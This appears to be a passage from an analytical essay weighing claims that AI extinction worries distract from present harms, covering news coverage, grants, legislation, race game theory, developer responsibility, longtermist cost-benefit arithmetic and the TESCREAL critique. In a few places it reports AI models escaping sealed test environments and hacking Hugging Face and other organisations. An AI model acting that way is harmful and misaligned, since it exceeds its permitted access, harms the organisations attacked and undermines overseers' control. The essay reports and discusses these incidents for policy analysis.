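In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos analysed 42,853 English-language articles about AI published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out the negative effects each article described, and sorted these into six categories. Risks to society came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content, effects on people's thinking and, in fifth place, existential risks.

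The period includes both open letters and the British summit, so extinction didn't dominate the news even when the safety camp was getting more publicity than ever. However, Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they selected, partly because of paywalls, and newspapers that charge readers may cover AI differently. Environmental risks came last, behind existential ones, which gives some support to critics who think the press neglects data centres. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found significant differences between countries in the coverage of every kind of AI risk except privacy and security.

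The count ended almost two years before Coxon resigned. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) described a "tidal wave" of coverage but gave no figures. Existential risk probably ranked higher that month than the fifth place it held in the count.

Extinction can take up a larger share of AI coverage without reducing the number of stories about other aspects of AI. Suppose a newspaper used to run ten stories a week about AI, one of them about extinction, and now runs forty, with fifteen about extinction. Extinction's share has risen from 10 per cent to almost 38 per cent, but the paper also runs 25 stories on other aspects of AI instead of nine. Each additional story about extinction would have replaced one of those other stories only if the total had stayed at ten. Such replacement does happen where space or time is limited, as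 on the front page or in a television interview with one guest.

### Money and talent

Grunewald also looked at grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after both open letters, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. It renewed its support for DAIR the same month, also at a higher yearly rate. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

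So the leading critics did not lose their funding when extinction became a popular subject. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, and evidence from 2023 can't show a slower change. The critics' organisations might also have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction, depending on where the money for safety work would otherwise have gone. A donor with ties to effective altruism might have spent it on preventing pandemics or malaria rather than on algorithmic bias, in which case AI ethics lost no funding.

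Researchers are harder to divide between the two fields than money is, since a doctoral student usually writes only one thesis. Silva counted conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found nearly twice as many on ethics as on safety, so safety has not left ethics without researchers. But these totals don't show which field new students are choosing or which experts governments consult.

Some critics think fear of extinction attracts investment to AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the fear expressed by wealthy people in rich countries increases investment in the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both impressed investors and frightened people.

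### Lawmakers' time

A committee of the British House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

The laws and orders that followed the 2023 letters mostly dealt with both present harms and large-scale risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, and also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans social scoring, sets rules for AI used in hiring, and requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale harm.

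In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that politicians can deal with present harms while they consider proposals about future ones. But the catastrophe bill failed, so this is a poor test of whether acting on catastrophic risks displaces action on present harms. The following year is a better test, because Newsom signed laws of both kinds. In September 2025 he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and two weeks later he signed a law to protect users of companion chatbots, including children.

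According to Understanding AI, more politicians in Washington than ever were discussing AI risk by mid-September 2026, but the House had just begun a seven-week recess and a new law looked unlikely before the new year. The warnings had taken up some of the politicians' time but had not yet displaced any federal law on present harms. They still could, because Congress passes few laws on AI and may have time for only one.

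A federal law on catastrophic risk would displace other rules most directly if it overrode state laws on problems such as biased hiring. Amodei's November proposals would let states pass stricter rules, so they avoid the worst of this. Swoboda and colleagues also mention the danger of a law that places requirements on companies only once their AI reaches some future level of ability. If lawmakers passed such a law and then considered AI dealt with, the distraction claim would be true of them, whatever the public worried about.

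### When worries compete

The idea that worries compete for a fixed budget is most plausible when they have to share something limited, such as time at a summit. At the British summit, by Grunewald's count, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they didn't mean to belittle those problems, and that countries could handle them better at home or through existing international talks. Still, the time ministers spent on runaway AI left them less time to discuss discrimination.

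Worries about AI also compete when their remedies conflict. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which people focused on existential risk might consider ineffective. A more serious conflict is over who may build powerful AI. Someone afraid of losing control of AI may want few developers because they are easier to inspect, while someone afraid of concentrated power wants many. An influential person can also create unnecessary competition between worries, as Tegmark did when he said that other issues cease to matter once we are all extinct.

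Worries about extinction and about present harms reinforce each other when warnings of extinction bring in new people or money, or when one rule helps with both dangers. Independent auditors can check AI systems for discrimination as well as hidden goals, and a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent both kinds. A present harm can also make a future one easier to believe. The hacking of Hugging Face, for example, was a crime against a company and also evidence that developers can lose control of AI agents.

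Trippenbach and colleagues want to use this deliberately. They propose to mobilise people over jobs and children, and expect the resulting pressure to produce rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Concern about present harms would then draw attention to extinction, which is the reverse of the distraction claim. An AI ethics researcher might still wonder how long the campaigners would remain allies of workers worried about their jobs. If Congress passed strict rules on superintelligence and nothing on jobs, the campaigners would have achieved their main aim without the workers who supported them getting any protection for their jobs.

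## How much power and responsibility developers are thought to have

According to the stereotype, members of the AI safety camp believe that developers have only some power over how AI affects the world. Critics say that the camp blames machines for what people do, and that it talks about the race to build AI as if nobody could stop it. If either criticism is right, the camp gives companies an easy excuse for avoiding responsibility. Critics also think the camp is reluctant to say who should be bound by rules on superintelligence.

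### Whether talk of machine goals excuses companies

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors complained that inflated language about AI "misattributes agency", shifting blame from companies to their models. But in 2026 Anthropic had reason to prefer the opposite description.

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its own had done anything similar. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that several Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked three organisations, starting as early as April. Anthropic then told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later backed away from the letter.

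A misconfiguration is a human mistake, so Anthropic's explanation puts responsibility where DAIR wants it. The explanation also suits the company, because a setting is quick to correct, whereas a model with bad goals would raise doubts about whether Anthropic should be building the next one. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI included the letter in a list of complaints about Anthropic. He held the company more responsible because he took its models' behaviour more seriously.

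DAIR's worry would be justified if a company told a court that it owed nothing because its model had acted alone. But the pause letter DAIR criticized called for companies to be liable.

### The race as fate

DAIR also described the race as a set of decisions that companies make for profit, not "a preordained path" on which we can choose only how fast to run. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, similarly argues in a Carnegie Council podcast that technology reflects deliberate choices about what to build and who benefits. The computer scientist Cal Newport adds that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they do along the way.

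Bristow and colleagues find this part of the stereotype odd. They say technical problems are easier than social ones and clearly within developers' control. Yet the safety camp, which supposedly sees a technical problem, doubts that developers can solve it, while AI ethics researchers see a social problem and think developers can do something about it.

Part of the puzzle comes from assuming that technical problems are easy. Nuclear fusion is a technical problem that engineers have worked on for decades. The rest comes from confusing the power to solve a problem with the power to avoid causing it. An engineer who can't design a safe bridge across a canyon can still refuse to open an unsafe one. A company can't end racism, but it can refuse to sell a facial analysis system that fails on darker-skinned women. So someone can doubt that anyone can align a superintelligence and still hold developers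 fully responsible for building one.

But refusing may not help if a rival goes ahead.

### Two labs and a penalty

Suppose two labs must each choose whether to pause or race. The table shows what each gets, with Lab A's result first.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Lab A therefore does better by racing whatever Lab B does, and the same is true of Lab B. So both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI companies' position.

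Now suppose a government fines any lab that races, and the fine costs the lab 2. If its rival pauses, a lab gets 2 from racing instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets from pausing. If its rival races, it gets −1 from racing and 0 from pausing. Each lab now does better by pausing whatever the other does, so both pause, neither pays the fine, and each gets 3. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect.

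Neither lab could reach this result alone, but both could together by asking for a law that punishes them both. Someone can therefore believe that a single developer has little power over the race and that people acting together could stop it.

Critics can reply that companies influence the numbers in the table. Racing alone is worth 4 partly because of what investors pay for, what governments buy and what the law permits, and companies lobby over all of these. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from May 2026, gives many examples of this lobbying. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a16z paid for a website which warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let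 China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on President Trump's AI plan and used it to support every proposal.

The critics' best argument is that a company that helps set the payoffs can't treat them as beyond its control. The two-lab example supports this, because a company that lobbies against the fine is choosing the race.

The argument applies only partly to the safety camp, since a16z and Meta aren't really part of it. But Transformer traces some of the race story to people worried about catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, supported two of the research organisations whose ideas seem to have shaped the Biden administration's belief that America had to reach AGI before China. Amodei proposed that allied democracies scale up AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals. Transformer gets most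 of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which makes the admission more credible.

### Arguments against inevitability from inside the camp

Some people who fear extinction have argued against fatalism about the race for years. In December 2022, before either of the famous open letters, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She described how colleagues reacted when she suggested trying to stop dangerous AI from being built. They had spent over a decade hoping to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, but thought it wildly ambitious to coordinate a large number of people. Grace warns that she had seen only her own part of the community, but her account is good evidence that the stereotype was fairly accurate about that part in 2022.

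Grace doubts that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma at all, because the winner of this race might die too. In one of her examples, two players each have 10 units of wealth, and building AI costs 1. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses everything. If the world survives, a player who built alone takes the other's 10. The average results are:

| | Other player holds back | Other player builds |
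|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Your best choice is now to do what you expect the other player to do, whether that is building or holding back. A race can still start out of fear, but a pause would hold without any fine as long as each player trusted the other to hold back.

With these payoffs, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below 45 per cent. But Grace made up the payoffs, and scored extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction were scored as ten times worse, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, below Hubinger's estimate. So a lab whose leaders believe such estimates has a weaker excuse for racing than one whose leaders think the danger is imaginary. Leaders who believe the estimates can still say that they don't trust their rivals, and one rival that dismisses the risk is enough to make the pause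 fail.

Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. Regulators in the United States banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without a treaty between them. These cases show that people don't always build whatever is profitable. They are less reassuring about AI, because a large part of the stock market depends on what Axios calls the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and it never depended on cloning in that way.

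Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disputes that America and China are in a race to AGI. In a 2025 paper on race rhetoric, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but that almost all the strong talk of a race comes from the West, often from people who profit from it. He writes that the race to AGI that does exist is between mostly American companies. The full title of his article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* continues "but U.S. companies are". He calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because believing the story could make it come true.

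There is some good evidence for his view. China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and concentrates on using AI across the economy. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that do want AGI, had raised about $2 billion when Transformer published its article, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Chinese companies have been closing the gap with models that anyone can download, so China could overtake America if America stopped, even if China had never meant to race.

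Legal scholars writing in Lawfare make a different objection, that a race needs a finish line and AI competition has none. They add that AI knowledge leaks and others copy it quickly, so a lead may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes racing because of the risk of catastrophe. It also denies that a race to AGI had begun, though it concedes that most industry leaders wanted one.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, this matters a great deal for responsibility, because a contest between companies in one country is the easiest kind to stop. Congress could impose the fine in the two-lab example without China's agreement.

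### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In a post with the same title, akrolsmir (2026) copied the launch-day list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

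The signatories wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They said society may therefore need "the option to buy time". They asked only for American support for an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They didn't propose a penalty for racing or promise to stop work themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to don't want a pause.

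The letter calls for someone to develop the tools to enforce a slowdown, but not yet to use them. Developing them is real work, because an agreement to slow down needs a way to check that nobody is cheating. The letter is strong evidence that the people behind it are not fatalists, because anyone who thought the race was beyond human control would not ask for tools to control it.

The letter is weaker evidence that its signatories accept responsibility. They risked little by signing, since both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The letter's claim that no company can easily slow down alone is also useful to a company, which can cite it when asked why it hasn't slowed down.

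OpenAI slowed down alone after the hack, pausing parts of its work on new frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep responsibly scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI's pause, like Anthropic's six-week delay, shows that a company can stop for a while, but not that it can stop for long without falling behind its competitors.

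A forum post from inside the camp, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, takes a more suspicious view of the companies' heads. Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all said that they would slow down if they could or that they wished they had more time. The post calls their insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief".

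### Resignations

Some employees have quit over their concerns. Before Coxon quit Anthropic, William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves. Understanding AI also mentions Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 because he felt he couldn't act with enough integrity there.

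Robert O'Callahan worked at Google on chips that would make AI much faster and cheaper. Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that he enjoyed the job and loved his colleagues, but resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Google can presumably make its chips without him, but being replaceable doesn't excuse a person from responsibility for what he helps to do. His resignation suggests that he felt responsible for his own contribution even if he had little power over the result.

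People can hold AI developers responsible for safety without fearing extinction. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, and resigned because he thought AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson's worries are mostly mundane. Robinson wants companies to change their culture because he thinks specific rules and new laws are not enough.

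A handful of people resigned, while more than 1,100 signed the letter, so resignation is not the camp's typical response. Many who stay accept Alexander's argument that careful people should be present when decisions are made. But that argument also assumes individual developers can affect what happens.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ends by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports the signatories' claim that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The signatories also accuse Anthropic of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*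 reports that the center also alleges Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting oversight.

The most important complaint is that Anthropic dropped a safety commitment in February 2026. Its 2023 safety policy would have required it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, even if its competitors carried on. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promises to act alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The stereotype attributes this same reasoning to the safety camp, but the center, one of the camp's best-known organisations, refused to accept it as an excuse. Amodei had signed the center's statement on extinction three years earlier.

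The list of signatories is weaker evidence about the camp than the text is. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the signatories include Max Tegmark, but also Pinker, who thinks tales of doom are confused, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist. A co-founder of Musk's xAI also signed. Some of these people may have signed simply because they dislike Anthropic.

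The statement also singles out for criticism the company with the highest score. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine developers, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports the scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral last at 0.33. The best of nine companies can still be unsafe, so the criticism doesn't contradict the ranking.

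The spread of scores is better evidence about developers' power than the statement is. All nine companies compete with one another, so if competition dictated their behaviour, they should have scored about the same. The grades depend on reviewers' judgement, and a company may write a better policy than it follows, but a gap this wide still suggests that developers have a lot of room to choose how they behave.

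Answering Calvin's complaints, Amodei listed things Anthropic had done at a cost to itself, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and fighting the Defense Department over how it could use the company's models. Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these were expensive. But if Anthropic claims credit for these decisions, it can't also say that the AI race leaves it no choice.

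AI ethics researchers also attacked the broken promise. On the AI Now Institute's site, Heidy Khlaaf says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She thinks its policy always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She and the center both blame Anthropic for the decision, but they fear different results.

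### Who answers to whom

The two sides differ more over remedies. DAIR wants disclosure and accountability rules for today's systems, whereas the safety camp's campaigners usually want governments to act before a dangerous model exists. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, wants a global treaty to pause frontier development.

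Some proposals fall between these, and either side could support them. The Frontier Act, a bill from the representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would license the very largest developers and let the government suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Center for AI Safety, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants compulsory insurance. He argues that private inspectors will grade leniently if the companies they inspect pay them. An insurer has a reason to be strict, because it pays when something goes wrong.

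| Remedy | Who proposes it | Who must answer, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of data and design | DAIR | Companies, to regulators and the public |
| Liability | DAIR; also the 2023 pause letter | Companies, to the people they harm |
| Compulsory insurance | Weil | Companies, to insurers with money at stake |
| Licences and power to suspend models | Obernolte and Trahan | The largest companies, to a federal official |
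| Prohibition or treaty | Future of Life Institute, PauseAI | Companies to governments, and governments to one another |

Much of the difference comes from the kinds of harm at issue rather than from a disagreement about who is to blame. A job applicant rejected by a biased program can sue the employer, but nobody could sue after an extinction, and even in a smaller catastrophe a company can't pay more than it is worth. People who fear catastrophe therefore have good reason to want rules that apply before any harm occurs, however responsible they think developers are. The call for "strong public buy-in" also resembles DAIR's demand that the people AI affects should have a say.

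Rules that apply in advance can still fail to hold anyone to account. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, complains that the Frontier Act would leave enforcement to a single under secretary of commerce and permanently stop states from acting instead. If that official weren't interested, nobody else could enforce it. A company could also avoid responsibility by supporting a treaty. Understanding AI judged one unlikely in the short term, so the company could keep racing and blame governments for the delay.

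The two labs don't need to care whether the penalty comes from a court, a regulator or a treaty, as long as they expect to face it, but the source matters a great deal to everyone else. A court can order a company to compensate an artist whose work it took, while a treaty on superintelligence would only improve her chance of staying alive.

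## Ties to effective altruism and longtermism

Many critics think the safety camp worries about the wrong dangers because its members are effective altruists and longtermists. The criticism could mean that the case for AI safety depends on longtermist ideas, that the people who make the case belong to the effective altruism movement, or that the movement's donors fund their work. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a researcher can take money from the movement's donors without sharing their views, and someone outside the movement can accept its arguments.

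### Counting future lives

About eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average across possible outcomes. In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom also counted people who don't exist yet. He supposed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it at any time. If each of them lives for a century, that makes 10^16 future lives, or ten thousand trillion. The same cut would then save 100 trillion lives on average, more than a million times as many.

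Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes Bostrom's conclusion that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Bostrom thought this estimate was conservative because it left out space colonies and digital minds.

Thorstad argues that such estimates are inflated, partly because of how they treat cumulative risk. To last a billion years, humanity has to survive ten million centuries in a row. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent in every century and we survive this one, we can expect about ten more on average. With a billion people in each, that is 10 billion future lives. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would save 100 million of them, hardly more than the 80 million it would save among people now alive.

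Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary, and a civilisation that learned to manage AI and engineered diseases might be safe for a very long time. They may be right, but the figure of 100 trillion lives then depends on a forecast covering millions of centuries, and forecasters predicted the last four years of AI poorly.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments couldn't act on Bostrom's argument. A state that accepted it would impose almost any burden on people alive now for a tiny cut in the risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for them. Voters wouldn't tolerate this for long. Shulman and Thornley add that people may reasonably worry about what longtermists would do with power if they weren't fully accountable for it. Shyam Sankar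 of Palantir expressed a similar fear when he compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard. But Shulman and Thornley were writing for a book called *Essays on Longtermism*, and want longtermists to commit to something more modest.

### The same case without future generations

Their alternative is cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It requires a value of a statistical life, which officials estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 workers would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current official value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes.

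There are about 340 million Americans, so cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 of them in expectation. At the official value per life, that is worth $4.8 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley make more cautious assumptions. They consider catastrophes from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war that kill at least five billion people, so they give each American a 5-in-9 chance of dying if one happens. They also use older values of a statistical life and discount the benefit because it comes later.

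| | Shulman and Thornley, cautious | Shulman and Thornley, less cautious | Extinction, at the current official value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk over ten years | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Share of Americans who would die | 5 in 9 | 5 in 9 | All |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million | $14.2 million |
| Yearly discount | 7% | 3% | None |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8 trillion | $4.8 trillion |

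They estimate that a ten-year programme against all three dangers would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the test even on the cautious assumptions. It also passes if they count only the years of life it would save for Americans who are already alive, a benefit of $517 billion.

Most of that money would go to pandemics, so the total is a poor guide to spending on AI. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At the current official value of a life, and before discounting, that spending would break even if it cut extinction risk by only about one in half a million, which would save about 700 American lives in expectation.

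The case for research on AI safety doesn't depend on counting future generations, but it does use longtermists' forecasts. Shulman and Thornley take their main figure from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10 per cent. He multiplied a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by a 20 per cent chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe. Critics who distrust longtermists' values may distrust their probabilities too, but the case holds at much lower ones. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and $10 billion of research would be worth funding if it removed a thousandth of that risk.

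### Where longtermism still matters

Longtermism still changes which precautions seem worth funding in a few cases. One is refuges, bunkers where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. They would save hardly anyone alive today, so cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build them, but a longtermist would value them highly. Shulman and Thornley would let the public decide. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

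Longtermists would also worry less about nuclear war than about AI. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent, but the chance that such a war permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only 0.1 per cent. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has much more reason than a longtermist to fear nuclear war.

A longtermist would also pay for measures too expensive to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley think these measures would reduce the risk only slightly, because governments would already have paid for the most effective ones. That seems right for research and monitoring, but less clearly so for slowing AI down, because a delay also means losing whatever good the AI would have done in the meantime.

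Suppose that a ten-year delay would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that powerful AI would have prevented one in five of the roughly 60 million annual deaths. The delay would save an expected 80 million people now alive but allow 120 million deaths that AI would have prevented, so someone who ignores future generations should oppose it, while someone who counts Bostrom's 10^16 future lives should support it. If the delay instead removed a 10 per cent risk, the level Evan Hubinger of Anthropic fears, it would save an expected 800 million people now alive, and both should support it.

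Longtermism matters most to people who think the danger is small but still want to give up a great deal to avoid it. MIRI's leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent, do not need longtermism to justify such sacrifices.

Some concern for future generations is also common outside the movement. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Ord thinks many moral views would treat it as especially bad for one generation to end humanity. They might do so because of what earlier generations handed down, not only because of what might come later.

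### The TESCREAL argument

Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru think longtermism is part of something larger and worse. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, while Torres was curating a series about eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The letters stand for:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to live much longer and gain new abilities.
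- Extropianism: people should settle space and become, or create, minds very unlike ours.
- Singularitarianism: people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism: the outlook of a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres set out their full argument in the journal First Monday in April 2024, and *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises it. The argument begins with the first wave of eugenics, when Francis Galton's followers wanted people with favoured traits to have more children and people they judged unfit to have fewer. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer a way to improve people within a single generation. Its supporters denied any link to the first wave. Gebru and Torres doubt this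 because twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six TESCREAL ideologies are closely connected to it.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the seven ideologies share members, rich backers and an eschatology (a doctrine about humanity's final fate) in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. They say the prejudices of the first eugenicists survive in the bundle. As evidence, they cite offensive statements by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and support for the work of Charles Murray, whom they regard as a scientific racist.

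"The TESCREAL Bundle" argues that the attempt to build AGI continues the eugenic project of making a superior being. It also argues that engineers can test whether a system with a definite purpose serves that purpose safely, but that nobody can list what to test in a system that is supposed to do everything. According to the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, such undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

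DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that people who try to build AGI use the language of safety to "evade accountability" while their products harm marginalised groups. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of AGI.

The engineering argument doesn't depend on any historical link between AI and Galton. It gained some support when the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. Its conclusion is also close to the position of Yudkowsky and Soares, who agree that nobody should build a general superintelligence now because nobody could be sure beforehand that it was safe. Yudkowsky would be happy if companies took Gebru and Torres's advice, even though they count his movement among the causes of the problem.

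The claim that the seven ideologies drive the race to build AGI is weaker. Gebru and Torres concede that people can work on AGI without subscribing to any of them. Money and national rivalry explain much of the race without them, and Anglo-American eugenics doesn't obviously explain why some Chinese companies also want AGI.

### Replies to the TESCREAL argument

The most common objection is that the acronym merges people who disagree. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. People outside the safety camp object too. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which examines the assumptions people make about AGI, warns that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who want a left-wing futurism, have called the whole idea a conspiracy theory.

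Torres's answer, reported in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), is that family disputes can be vicious but are still among relatives "who share most everything else". On this view, the quarrel between people who fear AGI and people who want it sooner is a "clash of eschatologies" within one secular religion.

The fullest reply to this is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published by a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan partly agrees, accepting that Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may not notice. Both think human minds aren't unique, the future will soon become very strange, and intelligent life should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats would similarly look alike to a medieval peasant, because both believe in elections and free speech.

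But Brennan accuses Torres of assuming that anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or colonise space. The peasant's view also has limited use, because a label that covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Andreessen, who wants no regulatory barriers, can't explain why either holds his view. Gebru and Torres list Andreessen among the bundle's influential supporters, yet he calls the worry about AI risk a cult.

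Torres also objects to the movement's thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify letting many people die. Brennan replies that moral philosophers often discuss repugnant cases, and that longtermist philosophers mostly treat this one as a paradox to solve. Effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of their philosophy, and Brennan admits that the danger lies in doing so. They call refusing to follow an argument to its end "getting off the crazy train", but few of them can say why they stop where they do. The obvious worry is Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, which, as Brennan points out, effective altruists condemned, though they did so after it had failed.

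Brennan thinks the disagreement is about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". People who expect AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, while others will worry more about the climate. Brennan is right about whether to study the danger, but philosophy does affect what people would give up to reduce it. In the example of the ten-year delay, two people agreed on every fact but still disagreed about the delay, because only one of them counted future lives.

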